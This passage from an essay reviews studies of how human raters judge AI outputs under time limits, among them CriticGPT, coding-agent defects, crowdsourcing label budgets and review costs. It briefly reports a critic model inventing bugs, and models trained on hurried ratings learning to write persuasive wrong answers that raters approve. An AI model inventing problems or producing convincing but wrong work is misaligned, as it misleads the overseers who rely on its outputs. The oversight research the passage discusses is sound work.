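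The researchers read the human reviews to find out why reviewers had missed so many bugs. They thought the main reason was that people made fewer comments than the models, followed by gaps in knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with a particular Python library, and then the difficulty of some bugs. This ranking is their impression, not an experimental result. If it is right, longer reviews would have caught some of the bugs, but only if reviewers had kept looking after finding something to comment on.

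Critiques that list more problems are more likely to include invented bugs and petty complaints. CriticGPT invented bugs more often than people did. When contractors started from its critique and could delete or add comments, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer. They were apparently better at rejecting false claims in the critique than at finding bugs it had missed, as one would expect if rejecting a false claim is easier than finding a bug.

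Contractors also rated the critiques. They saw four at a time, without knowing who had written them, and scored each from 1 to 7 on several points, including whether it missed anything serious and whether it invented a problem. They agreed with one another more when they had a description of a known bug. The description makes a critique much easier to check, because a rater can see at once whether the critique mentions the bug.

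A critic trained only on programs without inserted bugs performed far worse in automatic tests. The researchers suspect that raters' lower agreement on these programs made the training data less reliable. Contractors also tended to score their own critiques higher than independent raters did, so the person who wrote a critique is a poor choice to judge it.

In another test, the team ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer along with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second rater agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second raters reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings to only 6%.

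The gap between 24% and 6% overstates the effect of reading a critique, because CriticGPT also chose which answers the raters saw. If it had reported problems in only a quarter of the answers, including all of the 6% that second raters would have marked down anyway, they would have marked down 24% of the chosen answers without reading the critiques. Some raters may also have marked an answer down because they believed a false critique. The test still suggests that a critic is useful for deciding which answers need a second look, even if its explanations add little.

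### Eighty-two seconds to judge a comment on a story

Raters of critiques often have to work much faster than these reviewers did. In *Help Me Write a Story* (Rashkin, Clark and colleagues, 2025), 64 people judged AI-written comments on very short stories. They took a median of 82 seconds per comment, which included reading the story, writing a brief comment of their own, reading the AI's comment and answering several questions about it.

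The questions separated the two checks. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

| Question | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Is the comment specific to this story? | 0.61 |
| Does it address a real weakness? | 0.40 |
| Does it capture the biggest problem? | 0.33 |
| If it calls the story perfect, do you agree? | 0.15 |

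Raters agreed slightly less on whether a comment had found the biggest problem than on whether the problem was real. They agreed least when the model had found no problem, possibly because such verdicts are the hardest to check. But the cause may instead be differences in taste, since people differ on when a story is good enough. Rashkin and colleagues favour that explanation. They did not vary the time raters had.

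The researchers deliberately damaged three-quarters of the stories, for example by deleting a sentence. When a model rated a story as perfect despite a missing sentence, raters agreed 42% of the time. For undamaged stories, they agreed 58% of the time. The difference is surprisingly small for texts this short, although some of the deleted sentences may not have mattered much.

Writing criticism takes longer than choosing between two answers, and may take almost as long as doing the task. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, timed experienced annotators at three jobs involving summaries of Reddit posts:

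| Job | Average time taken |
|---|---|
| Choose the better of two summaries | 62 seconds |
| Describe the most important fault in a summary | 183 seconds |
| Write an ideal summary | 196 seconds |

Describing a fault took only 13 seconds less than writing a summary, and the difference could be due to chance. An ideal summary could be at most 48 tokens long, so describing a fault instead saved little writing. The gap would probably be wider for a program that takes a day to write. The same annotator also did all three tasks for each post, so the time spent reading the post may have counted mostly towards whichever task came first.

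Annotators in that study reported that 92% of their comments covered every important flaw. Saunders's raters, who aimed for similar coverage, found 27% of the planted flaws without help. The tasks differed, but the contrast is a reason not to rely on people's own estimates of how thoroughly they checked.

### One line of code and an explanation

Raters can struggle even when they have very little to read. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an assertion written by an AI model. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if the function's result breaks a stated rule. The programmers had to decide whether the rule was correct.

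Wrong assertions could look very plausible. One was for a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The assertion compared every pair except equal ones, so if the list contained only two fives, the function would correctly report a close pair but the assertion would raise an error.

Programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones. They rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 in both cases. The session of ten items took 45 to 60 minutes, or around five minutes per item. Programmers had only one line to judge and could see the function, so the difficulty came from the subtlety of the faults rather than the amount of text. More time might still have helped people who had thought of too few examples to try.

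Many items came with a comment explaining the assertion in plain English. Overall, these explanations did not make the programmers more accurate. Inaccurate or incomplete explanations led to worse judgements than accurate ones, and also made people more confident than they were with no explanation (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5). A rater given an explanation has to verify it as well as the code, and one who skips that step may judge the English description instead of the code.

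### Overseeing a coding agent at one's own pace

AI agents now often complete whole tasks, so the person in charge has to decide whether the finished work needs a closer look. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed automatic checks in two, and in the other two contained a silent defect, which the checks did not detect. The instructions warned participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

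Participants could inspect, test and edit the code for as long as they liked, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished work at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking them how sure they were would have identified few of the mistakes.

Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time came after they found the defect, because they then had to repair it and test the new version. The difference therefore does not show that another five minutes would have let participants fix the defects they missed.

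Comparing the tasks shows that harder items can take longer and still produce more errors, as in the earlier data on time taken. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in a billing task, which had the shortest average time, at 6.1 minutes. They fixed only 8% in a timetable task that took 8.7 minutes, where the agent had merged classes that ran back to back.

The researchers traced how each of the 43 unsuccessful attempts had gone wrong:

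| Where the attempt failed | Number |
|---|---|
| The participant never produced evidence that would reveal the defect | 34 |
| The participant produced such evidence but did not recognise what it meant | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

Most failures therefore happened before the participant had a test result that could settle whether the code was correct. In the billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Many people instead asked the agent to check its own work or reran the supplied example, which did not trigger the defect and so could not reveal it, however much time they had.

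Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the groups were small. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than those who rarely did.

Participants also improved after seeing how their first three solutions had done in fuller tests. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. The share who did some checking of their own stayed at about 92%, but more of their checks exposed the defect. The experiment had no control group without feedback, so practice may explain part of the gain.

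A visible failure may also have made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task that had failed the checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second result comes from only six people, so the real difference could easily be much smaller.

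## How much rating time a harder task should get

A company with 1,000 answers to judge and 500 hours of rater time could spend half an hour on each answer, or spend less time on the easy ones and more on the hard ones. The time and money it has for judging the answers is its evaluation budget. The argument for spending more of that budget on each hard answer depends on the assumptions that raters given the same time make more errors on hard answers than on easy ones, that extra time prevents more errors on hard answers, and that those errors do at least as much harm as errors on easy ones.

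### Do hard items gain more from extra time?

Raters usually make more errors on harder items when the time limit stays the same. With 15 seconds per document, for example, Rahbariasl and Smucker's participants were right far more often about railway accidents than about radio waves and brain cancer. But giving harder items more time requires a way to tell which items are hard. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) compared seven measures of a question's difficulty, including school grade, experts' ratings, length and number of reasoning steps. AI models did worse on harder questions by every measure, but questions that were hard by one measure were often not hard by another. A manager who gave extra time to long questions would therefore often pick different ones from a manager who relied on experts' ratings.

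The assumption that hard items gain more from extra time is often false. In the drift-diffusion model, accuracy at a deadline of t seconds is Φ(x), where x = v√t/s. An extra second raises accuracy at a rate of

xφ(x)/(2t),

where φ is the normal density. For a given t, this is largest when x = 1, which corresponds to an accuracy of 84%. Extra time therefore helps most on items that raters already get right about 84% of the time. On much easier items they have few errors left to correct, and on much harder ones the evidence builds up too slowly for another second to matter much.

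Suppose a rater has to divide a fixed amount of time between an easy item (v/s = 0.3) and a hard one (v/s = 0.1). To be equally accurate on both, they must spend nine times as long on the hard item. The table compares this with an equal split and with the split that gives the highest average accuracy:

| Total time | Average accuracy, equal split | Average accuracy, nine times as long on the hard item | Best split | Average accuracy, best split |
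|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 seconds | 71.7% | 65.6% | 13 easy, 5 hard | 72.4% |
| 72 seconds | 84.5% | 79.0% | 32 easy, 40 hard | 84.6% |
| 200 seconds | 92.0% | 91.0% | 52 easy, 148 hard | 93.6% |

The case for favouring hard items gets stronger when the rater has more time. With only 18 seconds, the rater should spend most of the time on the easy item, but with 200 seconds they should spend almost three times as long on the hard item as on the easy one. Aiming for equal accuracy gives the worst average in all three rows, though a company might accept that if every item has to meet a minimum standard.

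The best split also depends on how much harm an error does. If a mistake on the hard item is four times as harmful, the best split of 18 seconds becomes 5 for the easy item and 13 for the hard one. Hard items do not always have higher stakes. A wrong dose in a two-line medical note is easy to check for and could kill someone, while an error in an obscure proof might harm nobody. On a benchmark that weights every item equally, the two errors count the same. But some of the hardest judgements, such as whether the next AI model is safe, also have some of the highest stakes.

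### Three rules for setting the time

The models in earlier sections imply different rules for different kinds of difficulty. For a long task, the search model says that a rater needs

t = cL ln(1/(1 − P))

minutes to have a chance P of finding a single flaw, where L is the number of pages and c is the search constant. Time therefore grows in proportion to length. With c at two minutes per page, a 90% chance takes 4.6 minutes per page. Contradictions between distant pages would need even more time than this rule gives.

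For a subtle task, the deadline formula gives the time needed for a target accuracy as

t = (zs/v)²,

where z is the value for which Φ(z) equals the target. Halving the strength of the signal therefore quadruples the time. For 90% accuracy, z is 1.28. With s = 1 and time in minutes, an item with v = 0.5 takes 6.6 minutes and one with v = 0.25 takes 26.

Raters who can stop when they are sure need less time on average than raters with a compulsory viewing time. With a constant evidence threshold suited to each item, they would reach 90% accuracy in an average of 3.5 minutes on the item with the stronger signal and 14 minutes on the other. These averages still follow the inverse-square rule, but they are only 54% as long as the compulsory times. A generous limit can therefore use much less rating time. However, the rater has to demand twice as much evidence on the subtler item, and may not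 realise that it is subtle.

On a specialised task, extra time can't raise a rater's accuracy above its ceiling. In the speed–accuracy curve introduced earlier, which has a ceiling of 90%, a rater needs 114 seconds to reach 80% accuracy and 229 seconds to reach 89%. Someone who saw only the steady rise to 89% might pay for a lot of extra time to gain the last percentage point.

These rules are illustrations, because nobody has measured the constants for people who rate AI systems' work, but they show why a single time multiplier for all "hard" items would be a mistake.

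### When a longer check costs more than it saves

The rule for length says how much time a rater needs to find a flaw, but not whether finding it is worth that much time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, studies this question with the same exponential search model. Let F be the average time it takes to find an error that is present, p the chance that the output contains one, R the time needed to repair it, and C the cost of missing it, measured in minutes of later work. Someone who checks for V minutes expects a total cost of

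V + p(1 − e^(−V/F))R + pe^(−V/F)C.

The cost is lowest when

V = F ln(p/p₀), with p₀ = F/(C − R).

If the share of outputs that contain an error, p, is below p₀, checking takes more time than it saves. With Lijo's example values of F = 5, R = 10 and C = 600 minutes, p₀ is 0.85%. The best checking time is 12.3 minutes if 10% of outputs contain an error and 0.8 minutes if 1% do.

In the earlier search model, F equals cL, so this formula also says how checking time should change with length. Keep c at two minutes per page, p at 10%, and the same values of R and C:

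| Length | Time for a 90% chance of finding the error | Checking time with the lowest total cost | Chance of finding the error in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pages | 23 minutes | 18 minutes | 83% |
| 10 pages | 46 minutes | 22 minutes | 66% |
| 20 pages | 92 minutes | 16 minutes | 32% |
| 30 pages | 138 minutes | 0 minutes | 0% |

The best checking time first rises with document length and then falls to zero, because finding an error in 30 pages takes so long that checking would use more time than it saves. This assumes that a missed error wastes ten hours regardless of the document's length. If C − R grew in proportion to length, the best checking time would too. Giving longer tasks proportionally more time therefore makes sense if their errors waste proportionally more time, or if they contain errors more often.

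The formula also implies that, as long as p is above p₀, someone who checks for the ideal time lets errors through at a rate of p₀. A more accurate AI system therefore makes the work faster, because the person checks less, but leaves just as many errors in the finished work. Making errors easier to find lowers p₀ and so improves the finished work.

People who overestimate the AI system's accuracy will check too little. In Lijo's model, someone who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value loses up to 6.7F minutes per item, or 33.5 minutes in the example. Someone who believes it is ten times its true value loses 1.4F, or 7 minutes, if the true rate is high enough to justify checking. Assuming a high error rate is therefore safer when the rate is uncertain.

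Lijo tested parts of the model with an AI system, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as the reviewer. It checked short briefs that each contained nine financial figures. The prompt set the time for each lookup at 3 minutes and the time lost to each missed error at 10 hours, so checking every figure saved time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but it almost always looked up either all nine figures or none. At an error rate of 2%, it checked no figures in three out of four briefs, and at 10% or more it always checked all nine.

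In another part of the experiment, 30% of the briefs contained an error but the prompt gave the rate as 3%. The reviewer then looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs still contained an error after its review, compared with none when it knew the true rate. It missed an error only when it had not looked up any line that would have exposed it. Similarly, most of the programmers who missed silent defects in Dissanayake's experiment had never produced the evidence that would have revealed them. But an AI model following costs written into its prompt is weak evidence of how people would respond, especially as people may not know what a missed error costs.

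### More minutes, more raters or better raters

A company can also spend extra money on a second opinion. Suppose that five raters judge the same item independently, and the majority decides. The table compares this with giving one rater five times as long, using the deadline formula:

| Accuracy of one rater in the original time | Majority of five raters | One rater with five times as long |
|---|---|---|
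| 80% | 94% | 97% |
| 60% | 68% | 71% |
| 40% | 32% | 29% |

Both methods help when raters tend towards the right answer and do harm when they tend towards the wrong one. In *Bias in the Loop*, 21% of workers accepted the correct figure for BlackBerry. A majority of five such workers would accept it only 7% of the time.

The single rater does slightly better in the first two rows because a vote records which answer the evidence favours but not how strongly. If the five raters reported the strength of their evidence and a program added it up, they would match the single rater exactly. Using a single rater also saves reading time on a long document, because five raters would each have to read it. But the model assumes that the single rater keeps finding new evidence. Someone who has misunderstood a sentence may reread it the same way, and a second rater might not share the misunderstanding.

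When only some raters can recognise a flaw, the company's chance of catching it depends heavily on how it combines their verdicts. If 30% of raters would spot a subtle error, a majority of five will reject the answer only 16% of the time, but at least one of the five will object 83% of the time. The company could therefore send every objection to an expert instead of counting votes. However, if each rater also has a 5% chance of objecting to a correct answer, at least one will object to 23% of correct answers, so the expert would have many false alarms to review.

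One rater who is right 75% of the time is about as accurate as the majority vote of eleven independent raters who are each right 60% of the time. An expert with that accuracy who costs ten times as much per judgement would be slightly cheaper than the eleven weaker raters. Adding more votes doesn't help if the weaker raters are right only half the time.

### Collecting more labels on doubtful items

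Researchers on crowdsourcing have worked out how the number of labels needed depends on the quality of the raters. Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, consider yes-or-no questions that are all equally hard. Rater j is right with probability pⱼ, and the quality of the crowd is

Q = average of (2pⱼ − 1)².

A crowd that always answers correctly has a Q of 1, and one that guesses has a Q of 0. To bring the error rate down to ε, the number of labels per item has to grow in proportion to

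(1/Q) ln(1/ε).

If every rater is right 60% of the time, Q is 0.04, and if every rater is right 75% of the time, Q is 0.25. The weaker crowd therefore needs about six times as many labels. Cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% doubles the number of labels either crowd needs.

Karger and colleagues give a method that achieves this rate without anyone knowing in advance which raters are good. It assigns items to raters at random, then repeatedly estimates the answers, giving more weight to raters who seem more reliable, and updates each rater's estimated reliability based on how well they match those answers. They also prove that adaptive assignment, which chooses each new assignment based on earlier answers, can't improve on this by more than a constant factor. This surprised them because adaptive assignment seems less wasteful. But their result assumes that raters come and go, so a company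 can't find the good ones and rehire them. They conclude that getting the full benefit of adaptive assignment requires a reliable system for tracking raters' reputations.

The result changes when some items are harder than others. In Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing*, each item has a chance h that even a perfectly careful rater would see it as a "yes". Its clarity is

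λ = (2h − 1)²,

which is 1 if all careful raters see it the same way and 0 if they split evenly. The number of labels an item needs is proportional to 1/λ. This is another inverse-square rule, because 2h − 1 measures how strongly opinion leans towards one answer.

Khetan and Oh's adaptive method first collects a few labels on every item. It settles the items on which the weighted labels clearly favour one answer, then collects more labels on the rest, repeating this over several rounds. The number of labels it needs depends on the average of 1/λ over all the items. A fixed scheme has to give every item enough labels for the hardest one, so the number it needs depends on the largest 1/λ.

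Suppose that 90% of items are perfectly clear and the other 10% split careful raters 60 to 40. Then λ is 1 for the clear items and 0.04 for the hard ones, so 1/λ is 1 and 25 respectively. The average of 1/λ is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 25 = 3.4, about a seventh of 25, so the fixed scheme needs about seven times as many labels as the other scheme, ignoring constant factors. If all the items were equally hard, the two schemes would need similar numbers of labels.

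This strongly supports putting more effort into harder items, with two qualifications. The model counts labels rather than minutes, so it doesn't show whether the extra labels should come from hurried or unhurried raters. Khetan and Oh also define the right answer as the one most of the crowd would give, so the model doesn't count it as an error when an item fools most people. On a question like the BlackBerry one, an adaptive scheme would quickly settle on the popular wrong answer and use its remaining labels on other items.

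### Ratings for training can be cheaper

If the ratings will train a model, a company may not need accurate ratings of every hard item. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how to divide a budget between accurate labels at $1 each and unreliable ones at $0.10, with prices in an invented currency. They trained a language model on the cheap labels first and the accurate ones second, then tested it on questions with known answers. The best mixture changed with the budget:

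| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

On a small budget, it is better to buy many cheap labels, because the model cannot learn the task from a few accurate ones. Once the model has learned most of what it can from cheap labels, it is better to buy accurate ones. With a budget of $257, the best split was roughly half the money on each kind.

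A small language model, not hurried people, produced the cheap labels. Quick human ratings might work equally well if the raters' errors were random. They would work less well if hurried raters consistently approved persuasive wrong answers, since a model trained on those ratings could learn to write such answers.

Another way to save is to collect labels only on easy questions. Hase and colleagues trained models on either easy or hard questions and tested them on hard ones. They measured success as

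(E − U)/(H − U),

where E, H and U are accuracy on the hard test after training on easy questions, on hard questions, and on none. If a model scored 50% untrained, 60% after training on hard questions and 58% after training on easy ones, the easy questions would have delivered 80% of the gain. In their experiments with models up to 2024, the figure was usually between 70% and 100%.

When hard labels cost twice as much as easy ones, training on easy questions often gave better results than spending the same money on hard ones. Training on easy questions also did better when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty between the training and test questions grew. In one test on university-level science questions, training on eighth-grade questions produced 74% of the gain from training on university-level ones, and training on third-grade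 questions produced 57%.

These results weaken the case for spending a training budget on the hardest items, at least when the model already has the relevant knowledge from its earlier training. Evaluation still requires correct labels on hard questions. Hase and colleagues needed them to find out that training on easy ones had worked, and a company checking its own model would need them too. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments can't show what happens on questions that nobody can answer reliably.

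### Dividing time by the model's confidence

An AI system's stated confidence is an easy guide to which of its answers need a longer look. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this by asking people to predict whether school students would pass a class. Each participant saw ten facts about a student, such as past failures and absences, along with an AI system's prediction.

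In the first experiment, the researchers gave 47 people 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, in random order, and reversed some of the AI system's correct predictions. Participants rejected 48% of these false predictions with 10 seconds and 67% with 25. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the confidence interval for the trend implies an increase of about 2 to 27 percentage points over those 15 seconds. For the other students, participants disagreed with the AI system about 10% of the time at every limit, so the extra seconds did not make them reject its predictions indiscriminately.

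In the second experiment, 479 people worked in five groups. Those in the confidence-based groups had 25 seconds when the AI system was unsure and 10 when it was confident:

| Group | Accuracy on all students | Accuracy when the AI system was wrong and unsure |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 seconds for every student | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| Time based on the AI system's confidence | 61.0% | 37.5% |
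| Same, with the confidence shown | 61.9% | 43.8% |
| No AI prediction, 25 seconds for every student | 61.9% | 61.8% |

Giving participants more time when the AI was less confident did not raise overall accuracy. They caught more of the AI's low-confidence errors only when they could also see whether its confidence was high or low. No group saw the confidence level but had equal time for every student, so seeing the confidence level may have helped more than the extra seconds. People who saw no AI prediction did far better on the students the AI was unsure and wrong about, which suggests that even 25 seconds was not enough to undo the influence of a wrong prediction.

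Rastogi and colleagues proved that their rule would be best if extra time raised accuracy when the AI system was unsure and lowered it when the system was confident. In practice, participants who had only 10 seconds for each confident prediction accepted 84% of them, compared with 88% in the group with equal time. The researchers suspect that the longer slots for doubtful predictions made the AI system seem worse than it was. The system's confidence was also a weak guide to its accuracy, since its confident predictions were right only 70% of the time.

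Confidence-based rules are also weak for rating persuasive AI systems because they give the least time to confident wrong answers, which raters most need help to catch. A company can limit this risk by fully reviewing a random sample of the confident answers and raising the minimum time if the sample contains many errors.

### What reviews cost in practice

Reviewing professional work can take a large share of the time needed to produce it. *GDPval* (2025) tests AI models on tasks from real jobs and compares their outputs with experts' work. According to figures Lijo takes from the paper, an expert needs 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an output, or 27% as long. At that rate, reviewing one model's output once for each of the 220 published tasks would take about 400 hours. The team has also released an automated grader, so people without the resources for this can still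 have outputs graded.

Review time limits how much an AI system can speed up work. GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes. If an expert reviewed every draft and never had to correct one, the job would still take 113.5 minutes, so the work could go at most 3.6 times as fast. If the expert redid every task on which the draft was not rated better than an expert's own work, the work would go only 1.12 times as fast.

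The 20-minute cap in the *Remote Labor Index* is less than a fifth of GDPval's average review time. This gap shows how far evaluators' practices differ, but not that either allowance is wrong, because the two tests use different tasks. A fixed cap also allows no more time for a project that took a freelancer a week than for one that took a morning.

There is little evidence that review time rises with task time, which weakens the case for setting review time as a fixed share of task time. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to judge an AI agent's answers to questions it had researched on the web. Before each review, participants estimated how long the task would take them by hand. These estimates did not predict how long they then took to review the answer, and the correlation was slightly negative (Spearman's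 ρ = −0.17, p = 0.083).

The study was a weak test of the idea. Participants could estimate no higher than "10+" minutes and the average estimates were above 7, so the scale may have hidden large differences between the longer tasks. Participants also estimated the task times without doing the tasks, and they thought aloud during the reviews. A test with jobs lasting from ten minutes to ten days might well find a positive correlation. But these reviews took between 6.5 and 8.7 minutes on average, about as long as people expected the task itself to take. If that is typical of short research tasks, GDPval's ratio of 27% would be far too low for them.

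How the agent presented its work also affected the reviews. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of requirements and assumptions. They also took longer with the list (9.0 minutes versus 7.1), and each display came with different questions, so the display's design may not explain the whole difference in accuracy.

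In a follow-up with 12 new people and a soft limit of five minutes, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared an improved version of the list with the agent's ordinary log. Participants who recognised a wrong answer took 3.8 minutes with the improved list and 4.5 with the log. Overall accuracy was similar, at 77% and 73%. But when participants wrongly accepted an answer, they were more confident with the improved list (4.8 out of 7, against 3.6 with the log). Better presentation can save time without preventing errors, and it may make raters less inclined to ask for a second opinion.

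### Running a pilot before setting the limit

Since the constants in the formulas are unknown, a company has to measure how its own raters respond to time. It can start with outputs that have trustworthy gold labels and ask experts to sort them by whether the main obstacle to rating them is length, subtlety or missing knowledge. It can then randomly assign raters to several time limits, such as 5, 15 and 45 minutes, let them finish early, and log the time they take.

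To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the false positive rate from 40% to 20%, the company's pilot needs about 80 judgements of wrong outputs at each time limit. Detecting a fall from 40% to 30% takes about 350. These numbers assume independent judgements, so a pilot with only a few raters or items would need more judgements. The pilot also has to include correct outputs, because raters with more time may reject more outputs whether or not they are wrong.

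Plotting the results separately for each kind of difficulty shows what to buy. Suppose the pilot found these false positive rates, which are invented:

| Main obstacle | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60% | 35% | 15% |
| Subtlety | 50% | 38% | 36% |
| Missing knowledge | 55% | 54% | 55% |

On long outputs, the error rate is still falling at 45 minutes, so the company could consider giving raters more time and a tool that finds the relevant passages. On subtle outputs, most of the benefit comes in the first 15 minutes. After that, the company could try a second rater or an AI-written critique that points to possible flaws. On specialised outputs, more time makes no difference, so the company needs experts. It should test any form of assistance at the same time limits, because a critique that helps a rater who has 15 minutes may mislead one who has 5.

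The next step is to work out how much extra review time it takes to prevent each error. Say the company has 1,000 long outputs, of which 10% are wrong, and that raising the limit from 15 minutes to 45 adds an average of 20 minutes to each review. The longer limit would add 333 hours in total and prevent 20 false approvals, or about 17 hours for each one prevented. If half the outputs were wrong, the same 333 hours would prevent 100 false approvals, or about 3.3 hours for each. The company can then compare the cost of those hours with the cost of preventing an error by using experts or assistance, and with the harm that a wrong approval would do.

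Whoever sets the time limit should repeat the pilot whenever the AI system changes substantially. In Wen's experiment, raters with the same three minutes approved many more wrong answers after the model's training, so a limit that works for one version of a model may be too short for the next.
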